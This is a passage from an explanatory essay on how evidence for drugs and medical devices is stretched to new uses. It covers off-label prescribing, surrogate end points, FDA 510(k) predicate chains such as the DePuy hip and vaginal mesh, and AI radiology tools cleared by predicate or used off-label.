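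Fleming and DeMets give several similar examples. Quinidine kept 50% of patients with atrial fibrillation in a normal rhythm for a year, compared with 25% of patients not taking it, but across six trials it also raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%. Milrinone improved the pumping of failing hearts and let patients exercise more, but in a large trial 29% of patients on it died, compared with 23% on placebo. Surrogates aren't always misleading. In a Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. But a doctor who sees only an improved reading can't tell whether a drug is lowering her patient's risk of death, as simvastatin did, or raising it, as encainide did.

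Off-label prescribing is especially vulnerable to this problem because a doctor who tries a drug on a new group of patients usually learns only whether their measurements improve. A trial of the approved use, by contrast, may have followed patients long enough to count deaths.

### A clotting drug outside haemophilia

Recombinant factor VIIa is a manufactured version of a protein that helps blood clot. The FDA approved it in 1999 for people with haemophilia whose immune systems attack the usual replacement clotting factors. Surgeons and emergency doctors reasoned that if the drug stopped bleeding in people whose blood hardly clots, it might also help other patients who were bleeding heavily. *Off-Label Use of Recombinant Factor VIIa in U.S. Hospitals* (Logan, Yank and Stafford, 2011) estimated that off-label use in hospitals grew more than 140-fold between 2000 and 2008. By 2008, 97% of the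 drug's hospital use was off-label, mostly for heart surgery, injuries and bleeding in the brain.

The first trial of recombinant activated factor VII for bleeding in the brain was encouraging. Mayer and colleagues reported in 2005 that among 399 patients, 18% of those on the drug died within 90 days, compared with 29% on placebo. The drug also limited the growth of the bleed. *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Activated Factor VII for Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2008) describes a larger trial by the same researchers, with 841 patients. The drug again limited bleeding, which grew by 26% on placebo and 11% on the higher dose. But 29% of the patients on that dose died or were left severely disabled, compared with 24% on placebo. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did not show the hoped-for benefit to patients.

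The drug's benefit in people with haemophilia did not carry over to off-label use, and neither did its safety. It caused clots in the arteries, which can lead to heart attacks and strokes. Levi, Levy and colleagues (2010), in *Safety of Recombinant Activated Factor VII in Randomized Clinical Trials*, pooled 35 trials and found these clots in 5.5% of people on the drug and 3.2% on placebo. Among those aged 75 or over, the figures were 10.8% and 4.1%. People with haemophilia clot poorly and are often young, so doctors could learn little from their record about the risk to a 75-year-old with narrowed arteries.

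Some doctors gave factor VIIa to patients who were bleeding to death after everything else had failed. The trials provide less evidence about this use, because few of their patients were in that position. But such cases could hardly account for a 140-fold increase in use.

### A cancer drug in the eye

The off-label use of bevacizumab has been successful and large in scale. FDA approved the drug in 2004 for advanced bowel cancer. It blocks VEGF, a protein that makes new blood vessels grow, which helps to starve tumours. VEGF also drives the growth of the abnormal vessels that leak under the retina in wet age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In 2005 eye doctors began injecting tiny amounts of bevacizumab into the eye, and patients' sight seemed to improve.

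The same company, Genentech, was developing a closely related drug, ranibizumab, for the eye. Ranibizumab preserved sight clearly better than a sham injection in trials, and FDA approved it in 2006. It cost about $2,000 a dose, while a pharmacy could divide a vial of bevacizumab into doses costing about $50 each. Genentech had little reason to pay for a trial that might show its cheaper drug was just as good, so the US National Eye Institute paid for one.

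*Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (CATT Research Group, 2011) reported a trial that randomised 1,208 patients to one drug or the other, given either every month or only when needed. After a year, patients treated monthly could read 8.0 more letters on an eye chart with bevacizumab and 8.5 more with ranibizumab. The investigators had decided in advance that a difference of up to five letters would not matter. Patients treated only when needed gained 5.9 letters on bevacizumab and 6.8 on ranibizumab.

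The results on safety were less clear. Serious medical problems, most of which led to a hospital stay, affected 24% of patients on bevacizumab and 19% on ranibizumab. The difference may have been chance, because the excess was spread over many conditions that no one had previously linked to drugs of this kind. A 2014 Cochrane review of nine trials found no clear difference. The new use also created a risk that the cancer trials could not have revealed. In 2011 the FDA warned doctors that at least twelve patients in the Miami area had developed serious eye infections from contaminated syringes, which a pharmacy had filled by dividing vials.

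This extension may have worked when the other two failed because the drug acted on the same protein in both diseases, and trials of a close relative had already shown that blocking this protein helped the eye. Doctors could also observe the outcome that mattered by testing how many letters a patient could read, whereas cardiologists had observed heart rhythm rather than survival. These differences are suggestive, but reasons are easy to find once the results are in, and factor VIIa also had a good mechanism and a promising first trial.

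### Adult drugs in children

Doctors and researchers remember these three drugs because their results were dramatic, which makes them a poor guide to how often extensions succeed. Trials in children are a better guide. They test a drug that already works in adults, usually for the same disease, and there are many of them because American law rewards companies for running the paediatric studies that the FDA requests.

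Wharton, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Pediatric Exclusivity on Drug Labeling and Demonstrations of Efficacy*, examined 189 drugs for which companies had completed paediatric studies between 1998 and 2012. The FDA granted a new or broader paediatric indication for 108 (57%). Momper, Mulugeta and Burckart (2015), in *Failed Pediatric Drug Development Trials*, put the failure rate at about 42%, counting trials that did not establish either efficacy or safety.

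Even the 57% depends partly on adult evidence, because FDA let some companies extrapolate efficacy from adults. *Extrapolation of Adult Data and Other Data in Pediatric Drug-Development Programs* (Dunne, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2011) examined 166 products studied between 1998 and 2008. Of the products for which FDA allowed extrapolation, 61% gained a new paediatric indication or an extension to a new age group, compared with only 34% of those whose efficacy had to be established entirely in children. The second group was small, and FDA had presumably refused extrapolation where it had the most doubt.

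For most of the newer antidepressants, trials did not confirm a benefit in depressed children. The extension had seemed modest, and a doctor who gave Exemplin to a depressed ten-year-old would have had good reason to expect it to work. By 2004 FDA had reviewed 15 trials of these drugs in children and adolescents with major depression, and only three had shown a clear benefit, two of them for fluoxetine. Across 24 trials in depression and other conditions, about 4% of the young people on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, although none of them killed themselves.

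But a drug that fails a trial may still work. Bridge, Iyengar and colleagues (2007) pooled the antidepressant trials and found that 61% of young people with depression improved on the drugs and 50% on placebo. A single trial can easily miss an effect of that size. Sometimes trials fail because of the doses they compare. *Pediatric Antihypertensive Trial Failures* (Benjamin, Smith and colleagues, 2008) examined six trials of blood pressure drugs in children, three of which had failed to show that higher doses worked better. The successful trials had compared doses that were further apart. Some of the 42% are therefore probably drugs that work in children but weren't tested well enough.

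The tested drugs probably also differ from off-label uses in general. A company gains most from extra market protection on a drug that already sells well to adults, so companies study profitable drugs more than old generics. FDA asks for trials where it sees a possible benefit to children, which leaves out many unpromising ideas. But no one needs a trial when the benefit is obvious, so some of the easiest successes are left out too. Extending a drug from adults to children with the same disease is also usually a smaller step than extending it from depression to back pain. Drugs used for new diseases therefore probably succeed less often than drugs used in new age groups, but the paediatric trials can't be used to estimate how much less often.

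### How much a doctor's impression adds

Doctors try a drug off-label and keep using it if patients seem to do well. This should weed out some failures, so the uses they keep should work more often than the ones they first thought of. How much more often depends on how easily an ineffective drug can seem to help.

As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose that doctors try 100 new uses of existing drugs and that 40 of them work. Suppose also that, based on clinical impression, doctors endorse 80% of the uses that work and 50% of those that don't. The 50% figure is plausible because half of the depressed young people in the pooled trials improved on placebo, and a doctor who had given them a useless drug would have seen the same improvement. Doctors would then endorse 32 of the 40 uses that work (0.8 × 40) and 30 of the 60 that don't (0.5 × 60), so only about 52% of the endorsed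 uses (32 of 62) would work.

In this example, endorsement by experienced doctors raises the chance that a use works from 40% to 52%. Their judgment is somewhat informative, since only 8 of the 38 uses they rejected (21%) would have worked. But a patient who receives an endorsed treatment still has only a slightly better than even chance that it works.

Agreement among doctors may not help much either. If a second doctor's impression were independent of the first doctor's, a use that both endorsed would work about 63% of the time. But if both are seeing patients who would have recovered anyway, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second opinion will add less.

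Now suppose that researchers run a good trial of each use instead. The trials also detect 80% of the uses that work, but they pass only 5% of those that don't. As a result, 32 uses that work and 3 that don't would pass, so about 91% of the uses that passed would work. The trials' only advantage is that they screen out 27 ineffective uses that the doctors would have kept.

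## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

In 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer usually redesigns a device and relies on the record of an older one with the same purpose. This differs from prescribing Exemplin for back pain, which puts an unchanged drug to a new use.

Most devices that FDA reviews, including AI tools, reach patients this way. Shapiro (2014) reports in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that about two-thirds of the devices entering the US market each year need no review before sale. Of the rest, about 98% go through 510(k) clearance and 2% through premarket approval or a variant of it. In the 2013 fiscal year FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 approvals.

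### The test in order

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains the test to manufacturers and reviewers one decision at a time. One example is a knee implant with a new coating, called coating X.

The reviewer first checks that the company has named a predicate that is lawfully on the market. The maker of the knee implant names another knee implant, which has coating A. Almost any cleared device qualifies, however old. A device becomes ineligible only if FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. A company can therefore name a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

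Next, the two devices must have the same intended use. Intended use here means the device's general purpose, which is broader than its indications (the diseases and patients it is for). For example, one metal plate may be indicated for breaks in the middle of a long bone and another for breaks near the end, but FDA treats their intended use as the same because both are for holding broken long bones together. The indications can differ as long as comparison with the predicate can settle any problem the new ones raise.

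FDA gives an example of indications that differ too much from the predicate's. Surgeons use a tool to destroy small areas of heart tissue, and its maker wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation. This treatment requires a maze of scars across the heart's upper chambers. The predicate's record shows that the tool destroys tissue safely, but not whether the maze restores a normal rhythm or how often it damages the heart. FDA would call this a new intended use and require premarket approval.

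FDA has some discretion in how broadly it describes a use. Cytori wanted to compare its devices for extracting stem cells from fat with earlier devices that collected cells from blood and bone marrow. The company described the purpose as extracting cells from tissue. FDA rejected the comparison because it counted each tissue as a different use, and a federal appeals court deferred to the agency. Only about 10% of FDA's findings that a device is not equivalent to an earlier one rest on a new intended use.

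The reviewer then compares the technology, including materials, design and energy source. If there is no significant difference, FDA clears the device at this point. Coating X differs chemically from coating A, so the review of the knee implant continues.

The fourth decision is whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and is important for the new device. For coating X, the reviewer asks whether the body tolerates it and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone. Both questions also applied to coating A, so the knee implant passes. A laser for dissecting embryos would not pass if its predicate were a mechanical tool, because the laser's heat might harm the embryo and the older tool produced no heat. FDA says it rarely refuses a device at this step.

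The reviewer turns to performance data only after that. The company must use sound test methods, and the results must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The knee company can borrow its methods from a hip implant that already has coating X. Laboratory tests of strength, wear or sterility are often enough, and sometimes the company adds animal tests. According to Shapiro, the larger of FDA's two device review offices asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions. Congress has told the agency to request only the minimum information it needs to judge equivalence, though a submission can still run to thousands of pages.

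FDA will refuse to clear a device if the company uses one predicate to show that it has the same intended use and a second, with a different intended use, to show that it has the same technology. But a company may combine features from several devices that share an intended use. FDA's example is a dialysis catheter whose outer part resembles one predicate and whose tip resembles another.

If a device fails the comparison with an earlier device for lack of data, its maker can submit it again with more data. If it fails for another reason, FDA puts it in the high-risk class, and it needs premarket approval unless the agency agrees that its risk is moderate and creates a new category for it.

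The test focuses reviewers on the differences between two devices. This saves a lot of work, but the comparison may not reveal a flaw that both devices share.

### The first predicates

The chain of comparisons began with the devices American companies were selling on 28 May 1976, when the Medical Device Amendments became law. Congress told FDA to sort all existing types of device into three classes by risk. New types would go into the highest-risk class by default and need premarket approval.

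This would have been unfair to new competitors. A company that already sold a catheter could go on selling it while FDA decided how to classify it, but a competitor with a nearly identical catheter would have had to seek approval first. Congress therefore let the competitor sell any device substantially equivalent to one on the market before that date, if it notified FDA 90 days in advance. The pathway is called 510(k), after the section of the amended Act that required the notice.

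Shapiro writes that Congress expected the pathway to be minor and temporary. But FDA took 14 years to classify the existing types of device and rarely issued the performance standards that were supposed to control moderate-risk devices, while companies kept submitting 510(k) notices. The 1976 law did not define "substantially equivalent", so FDA published a working definition in 1986, and Congress wrote it into law in 1990. The 1990 law also let companies compare a new device with a recently cleared one instead of tracing it back to 1976.

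The Institute of Medicine, a non-profit body that advises on health policy, reported in 2011 that nobody had systematically reviewed the safety and effectiveness of individual moderate-risk devices from before 1976, the ones at the start of the chain. It took some confidence from the fact that doctors were still using them. Shapiro, who defends the pathway, says that expert panels had reviewed these devices by type, without looking at specific products in detail. The evidence for many of the first predicates was therefore mostly that doctors had used them for years without obvious trouble. That is some evidence of safety, but doctors had also used encainide and flecainide without noticing that the drugs were killing patients.

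### What ten small steps can add up to

Suppose good evidence shows that an implant works in 90% of patients, and its maker then sells a modified version. The law requires version 2 to be as effective as version 1, but no study can show that two success rates are exactly equal. It can only rule out differences above a certain size. Suppose FDA accepts a study that rules out a loss of more than 2 percentage points. Version 2 might then work in only 88% of patients. If version 3 is compared with version 2 in the same way, it might work in only 86%. After ten such modifications, the success rate could be as low as 70%, even though every version passed the same strict comparison.

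That is the worst case, and a chain would rarely reach it, because some changes will help and others will hurt. Suppose instead that the changes are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that about two-thirds of them are within 2 points of zero. Independent changes partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After ten steps it is 2 × √10, or about 6.3 points. About 17% of such chains would end with a success rate below 84%, and about 6% would end below 80%.

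The changes may not average zero, either. If engineers keep what works and drop what doesn't, success rates will rise along the chain. But companies also change designs to cut costs or make a device easier to implant, and a small steady loss accumulates faster than random changes do. If each version is 1 point worse than the last, ten changes add up to a 10-point loss, but a study of any single change would probably miss the 1-point drop.

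Comparing every version with the original would cap the permitted loss at 2 points, however long the chain. It would also make a large accumulated loss much easier to find. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial needs about 3,500 patients in each group to rule out a 2-point loss from 90%, but only about 60 to detect a fall from 90% to 70%. Comparing with the original is only possible if it is still available and someone has measured how well it works. If version 5 had reached 95%, it would also be a mistake to let version 6 fall to 88% just because that is within 2 points of the original's 90%.

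Chains of ten steps are realistic. In Shapiro's sample of 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014, the median age of the predicates was about four and a half years. At that pace, a chain that started in 1976 would have reached 2014 in eight or nine steps.

Safety can drift as well as success rates. The last version may raise safety questions that the first did not, even if no version raised new ones compared with the version before it.

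### The DePuy hip

An artificial hip has a ball on a stem, which the surgeon fixes in the thighbone, and a cup that fits into the pelvis. In the ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, the ball and the cup were both metal. Surgeons hoped that large metal joints would wear more slowly and dislocate less often than other designs. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that the FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study.

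Metal-on-metal hips were in the high-risk class, and Congress had always intended such devices to go through premarket approval. But it had allowed high-risk types from before 1976, and devices equivalent to them, to use 510(k) clearance until FDA either moved the type to a lower class or called for approval applications. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for doing one or the other for the remaining types. By December 2012, FDA had still done neither for 19 types, including these hips.

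Ardaugh and his colleagues used FDA records to trace the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves. A company may claim equivalence to one part of an earlier device, so different parts of a hip implant can trace back to different devices. This is a weak basis for judging a joint, because how fast the ball wears depends on the cup it rubs against, and a ball and a cup with good separate records could still wear badly together.

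The warnings came from national registries, which record hip operations and any later operations to repair or replace the implant. DePuy had launched the ASR XL in at least some countries in 2004, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. In 2007, the year before the American clearance, the Australian registry reported high rates of repeat surgery for the ASR, the product line that included the XL, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that same year.

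As the two metal surfaces wore, they released tiny particles containing cobalt and chromium. Patients had unexplained pain and inflammation around the joint, and the metal may also have caused neurological and hormonal symptoms. Some hips were failing without causing pain. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) followed 74 patients in China for an average of just over seven years, and surgeons had to operate again on 18 of them (24%). The group was small and came from one centre, but the result is consistent with continued failures after the fifth year. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients*, Redberg says that some patients who have repeated hip operations end up needing walkers or wheelchairs.

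The long chain of predicates may not have caused the failure, since FDA might have cleared the same hip after a single comparison without asking for a clinical study. A trial with only about 120 patients in each group would have had a good chance of detecting a rise in repeat surgery from about 3% to 13%, but it would have had to follow them for five years. The metal surfaces do not fully explain the failure either. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*, no manufacturer has obtained approval for a metal-on-metal total hip since the agency began to require it in 2016, but FDA has approved two metal-on-metal systems that cap the patient's own bone, after their makers supplied clinical data.

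### Vaginal mesh

The hip implant was a high-risk device that reached patients because a transition took far too long. Vaginal mesh is a harder case for defenders of the pathway, because FDA considered it moderate-risk, the kind of device 510(k) clearance is now meant for.

Up to half of women who have given birth develop pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, uterus or bowel sags against the wall of the vagina. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* explains that surgeons began to reinforce the wall with plastic mesh because mesh had worked well in abdominal hernias and they thought of prolapse as a kind of hernia. Their success with narrow mesh slings for urinary incontinence also encouraged them.

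The clearances of pelvic mesh relied on a similar analogy. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces them to Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. Mersilene was the predicate for the ProteGen sling, a strip of mesh that supports the urethra, and ProteGen became the predicate for later pelvic meshes. None of these clearances required the manufacturer to show that mesh was safe in the pelvic floor.

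In 1999 FDA published guidance asking mesh companies to report how much force their product could withstand before it tore or burst, but not how it held up under repeated strain. Researchers then knew little about the mechanical properties of the pelvic floor, or about what would make a good mesh for it. A company could therefore show that its mesh was as strong as an earlier one without anybody knowing whether that was the right strength.

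*Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* reports that the ProteGen mesh eroded through the vaginal wall in 10% of cases. Erosion can lead to infection, chronic pain, perforated organs and death. ProteGen left the market, but the meshes that FDA had cleared by comparison with it did not have to be withdrawn.

Surgeons adopted the new meshes quickly, before full trial results were available. *Trends in Urogynecology* describes a worldwide rise in use from the early 2000s until 2008, when FDA issued its first warning after a surge in complications. FDA eventually reclassified mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse as high-risk. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* notes that this change affected only two of the 37 groups of surgical mesh.

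The hip implant's design had changed over many steps, but the more important change with mesh was where surgeons put it. If the intended use is defined as reinforcing weak tissue, repairs in the abdomen and the vagina can count as the same use, and the reviewer can go on to compare the strength of the materials. But experience with hernias could not show how often mesh would erode through the vaginal wall, just as factor VIIa's record in haemophilia revealed little about clots in older patients who were prescribed it off-label. FDA's 2014 guidance lists using a device in a different part of the body among the changes most likely to create a new intended use.

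### Devices with recalled predicates

The hip and the mesh are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often clearance by comparison goes wrong. Two studies published in JAMA in 2023 examined many more devices.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, found 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is FDA's most serious recall category and covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Forty-four of the devices had also had an earlier Class I recall.

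The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the 156 devices, and 56 of those 127 had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own, which the paper reports as 44.1%. The share for all 156 devices is between 36%, if none of the other 29 had a recalled predicate, and 54%, if all of them did.

This percentage alone can't show that recalled predicates are a warning sign, because all of these devices had been recalled. The study therefore also covered later devices. Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 as predicates for 265 new devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

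Even at six times the risk, a Class I recall can still be unlikely. If 0.5% of the controls had one, for example, about 3% of the devices with recalled predicates would. The ratio also doesn't show that the new devices inherited a flaw. Some kinds of device are more likely than others to injure people when they break, and matching may not fully remove such differences. A company that bases a new device on its own earlier one may also make both in the same factory, with the same weaknesses in quality control.

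Banning recalled predicates would do less than the study seems to suggest. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases the recall came later, so a ban applied at the time of clearance would not have stopped the new device, though FDA could have reviewed it again once the predicate's problem became known.

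The companion study covered 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. This is much less than a sixfold increase, but the two studies used different comparisons, and this one was not limited to the most serious recalls. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a finding that only 4.3% of cleared devices had a predicate with an ongoing recall.

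The companion study also found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, although an old predicate might seem like an outdated standard. One explanation is that the faults of a device used for twenty years have had time to appear. Another is that companies tend to cite old predicates for simple products that hardly change, such as condoms. A third is that a company citing a fifteen-year-old predicate makes one comparison where others might make three or four over the same period, so small losses have fewer chances to accumulate.

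Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards against bad choices of predicate. The companion study was more cautious, and said that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules on which devices companies may cite.

### The dispute over the pathway

In a 2011 report requested by FDA, the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k) clearance. Congress had designed the process in 1976 to establish whether a new device was equivalent to an old one, and the Institute argued that no reform could turn it into an evaluation of safety and effectiveness. The Institute also said it was not suggesting that any cleared device then on the market was unsafe or ineffective.

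Shapiro, a lawyer for the device industry, replied that the Institute was describing a pathway that no longer existed. Since 1990 the law has required a device with significantly different technology to be as safe and effective as a device already on the market, and FDA can demand clinical data to prove it. He also defended the pathway's focus on differences, arguing that if two knee implants differ only in their coating, repeating every test on the rest of the implant wastes money. In premarket approval, each company has to prove everything again because FDA generally can't use one company's data to assess another company's device without permission.

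Shapiro is right that reviewers now consider safety, and the Institute's account of the law does seem dated. But reviewers still establish only that the new device is as safe as another device. According to FDA's guidance, the agency relies in part on its earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. The agency may have based that finding on a still older predicate, and so on back to a device from before 1976 that perhaps nobody had studied closely.

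Testing only the differences between a new device and an earlier one is defensible only if the device's parts can be judged separately. They often can, as in FDA's example of a urinary catheter with a built-in thermometer, where the thermometer doesn't affect how the catheter drains urine. But in the metal hip, the ball and the cup wore each other down, so separate records for each were not enough.

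Shapiro compares the system to common law, in which judges follow earlier decisions and extend them to new cases. This makes clearance predictable, because a company can see what FDA accepted before and plan its tests to match. Unlike a high court, which can overrule a bad precedent, FDA has no authority to disregard an earlier clearance, according to Shapiro. It has rescinded only about 100 clearances since the pathway began, although it now grants almost 3,000 a year. Shapiro says FDA has other ways to deal with problems. Its reviewers often ask for data about faults found in similar devices, and it can move a whole type of device into the high-risk class, as it did with mesh.

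Both methods depend on someone noticing the faults. Registries exposed the ASR's faults because they recorded how many hips surgeons had implanted as well as how many had failed. Voluntary injury reports don't show how many people received a device. Published studies are also scarce. The *Scoping review* cites a study of 1,000 randomly chosen cleared devices, of which only 17.5% had any published research. Even Shapiro complains that outsiders can't see the basis for most clearances, because applicants provide the public summaries, which tend to be deliberately vague about testing.

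The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the recall data. Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 (71%) involved cleared devices and 21 (19%) involved approved ones. They concluded that premarket approval protects patients better. Shapiro pointed out that this ignores how many devices go through each route. If 98% of reviewed devices get clearance and 2% get approval, approved devices had about 13 times as many recalls relative to their numbers. He would also exclude 13 recalls of cleared devices because they involved high-risk types that FDA had not yet classified. That would lower cleared devices' share of recalls to 59%.

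Shapiro's correction refutes the original argument but, as he admits in a footnote, it doesn't show that clearance is the safer form of review. The 98% and 2% are shares of the devices FDA authorises, not of the devices in patients. More importantly, the devices that need approval are the most likely to kill someone when they fail. A faulty heart valve will lead to a Class I recall much more often than a faulty thermometer, however carefully FDA reviewed each.

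## AI tools tested for one task and used for another

Many AI systems in hospitals do one job, such as looking for bleeding on a brain scan. As with drugs and hip implants, people can rely on the original evidence for such a tool in situations it doesn't cover. A doctor may run the tool on patients unlike those in its tests, which resembles off-label prescribing. Its maker or a competitor may also cite it as the predicate for a tool that does something else.

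### AI devices on FDA's list

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* is a public list of AI devices that the agency has authorised for sale. In September 2026 it had 1,614 entries. Each entry's submission number shows which route the device took to authorisation. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, used these numbers to sort the list and found that 1,553 entries (96.2%) had gone through 510(k) clearance and 21 through premarket approval. The other 40 took the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. FDA creates a new category for such a device, and later devices can cite the original device as their predicate.

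The FDA authorised 42 AI medical devices between 1995 and 2015, and 335 in 2025 alone, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters of the devices on the list are for radiology.

But 1,614 is not the number of different AI tools on sale. FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, so it can miss devices whose summaries don't use those terms. A product also gets another entry each time its maker obtains a new clearance. Philips's EPIQ ultrasound machines, for example, have five entries between April and July 2025. Chatbots and similar systems are probably absent from the list. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* said FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI.

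Very few of the devices have been tested in a trial that measured whether patients did better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of every AI device that FDA had authorised by December 2025. He could link 34 of them (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated only three (0.2%) on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

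The 0.2% figure overstates the problem. Nobody would expect a mortality trial of software that makes an MRI scan faster, and FDA holds evidence that Lunde could not see, because its public summaries omit most of what companies submit. Still, the accuracy of an AI tool is a surrogate end point, like the heart rhythms in the arrhythmia trial. An accuracy test can't show whether a program that finds more small lumps in the lung saves lives by catching cancer early or sends people for risky biopsies of lumps that would never have hurt them.

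### From broken bones to breast cancer

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these AI devices came from devices without AI. In some radiology and haematology predicate chains, the most recent AI device dated from 2001.

Suppose one program measures the heart's chambers using rules an engineer wrote, and a newer program does the same job after learning from thousands of scans. The newer program may fail on images from a scanner that was missing from its training data. The older program's record has no information about this kind of failure, because that program never learned from scans.

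The same study found that the AI's task often changed along the chains, especially in radiology. It found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is only somewhat reassuring, because recalls are a poor way to detect inaccurate software. A doctor who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed may not find out for years, if ever.

The preprint *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how much a tool's task can differ from that of the device it descends from. It examines 98 radiology tools that FDA had cleared by October 2023 to help doctors detect, diagnose or prioritise disease. Of these, 25 help with diagnosis, and all 25 descend from two De Novo devices: QuantX, which assesses breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones.

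FDA authorised OsteoDetect, a tool for detecting fractures, in 2018. The maker of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, then cited OsteoDetect as its predicate. Transpara became the most common predicate for later breast cancer tools, and a prostate cancer tool's chain of predicates also includes it. Another fracture tool, BoneView, was the predicate for software that detects a collapsed lung. In a separate family of ultrasound tools, the maker of one that looks for coronary artery disease cited as its predicate one that looks for breast lesions.

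Youssef and colleagues report no such mismatches among the 67 triage tools in their sample, which move urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. All 67 descend from one device for brain scans, made by the company Viz.ai. Only 31 were for brain scans themselves, so the rest must have moved to other parts of the body. The researchers seem to have counted triage as a single function whatever the software was looking for. If they had applied that standard to the diagnostic tools, they might have found fewer mismatches there too.

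Moves like these may be common. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026) compared AI devices with their predicates and found at least 85, about one in 15, whose predicate was for a different region of the body. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with 510(k) submissions, so this count is unofficial and needs checking against FDA's clearance records. Its account of Transpara matches the preprint, but its account of another company, Clarius, is inconsistent. It describes Clarius's tools for the bladder, the prostate and a nerve in the arm as a single chain in one place, but gives a tendon tool as the predicate for the nerve tool in another.

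Innolitics also recommends what it calls a two-hop strategy. If a company's planned device is too different from any predicate, the company can first get an intermediate device cleared and then cite that one as the predicate. Each step looks modest to the reviewer. The earlier examples of predicate creep could have been unplanned, but here a consultancy is advising companies to do it.

When a tool moves to a new part of the body, Innolitics says, FDA has repeatedly asked how accurate it is there, so Transpara did not reach the market on evidence about broken bones. This is much better than what happened with vaginal mesh, whose makers did not have to show that it was safe in the pelvic floor. The bigger worry is that FDA may accept the same kind of evidence for the new tool as for its predicate, although errors have different consequences in the new setting. Most people who have a wrist X-rayed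 have just injured it, and many of them have a fracture. Most women who have a screening mammogram are healthy, so a tool with the same false alarm rate would raise many more false alarms for every cancer it found.

### Using an AI tool off-label

Doctors may use an AI device off-label, and FDA does not review the new use as long as nobody changes the device. For example, a hospital might have software that FDA cleared for finding pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays. A doctor could run it on a two-year-old's X-ray when no children's radiologist is on duty.

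A doctor who uses a device off-label should have a sound scientific reason for it. But Davis (2024) says in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that a doctor may not be able to make a fully informed decision about using an AI device this way. Doctors are not specialists in AI, and many AI models are black boxes, meaning nobody can easily tell how they reach their conclusions.

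The problem is especially clear when a tool is used on a new group of patients. A doctor who prescribes trazodone for insomnia can reason from how the drug works that it will probably cause drowsiness, whether or not the patient is depressed. She can't reason this way about the pneumonia software, because she doesn't know what pattern it learned from adults' X-rays. Small children have a large thymus, a gland in the chest that shrinks with age, and it can cast a broad shadow on an X-ray. She can't tell whether the software will mistake that shadow for pneumonia.

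Staying within the label may not solve this. Davis points out that the health data available for training tend to come from a fairly uniform population and often leave out people of colour. Software labelled for "adults" may therefore have been trained on data from very few adults of some ethnic groups. Using it on those patients is on-label but untested, like prescribing Exemplin to an 80-year-old.

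The inability to explain an AI tool's output may matter less than Davis suggests. Doctors could explain why they expected encainide and factor VIIa to help their patients, and they were wrong about both. An explanation is a reason to test something, and with AI, testing can be inexpensive. The hospital could run the pneumonia software on 500 old X-rays of children whose diagnoses it already knows, and it would learn more from the results than from most explanations. But the doctor on the night shift has neither an explanation of the software's output nor the results of such a test.

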